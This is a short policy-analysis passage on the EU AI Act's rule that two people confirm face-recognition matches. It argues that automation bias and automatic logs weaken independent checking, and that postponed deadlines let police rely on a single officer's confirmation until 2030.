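The rule restores required consent, but it guarantees less independent detection than it might seem to. Both people start from a match the software proposed, like a nurse doing a primed check. Because the software proposes people who look alike, both are likely to find its false matches hard to spot. The Act's preamble allows the software's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that an automatic log of both confirmations could be enough. Such a log, like two signatures on a drug chart, would not show whether the second person looked at the images before learning the first person's decision.

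The requirement is not yet in force. The EU postponed it along with other duties for high-risk AI, and *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market by then must comply only if they are substantially modified, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act would therefore allow a police force that buys face-recognition software before the start date to let one officer confirm its matches until August 2030.
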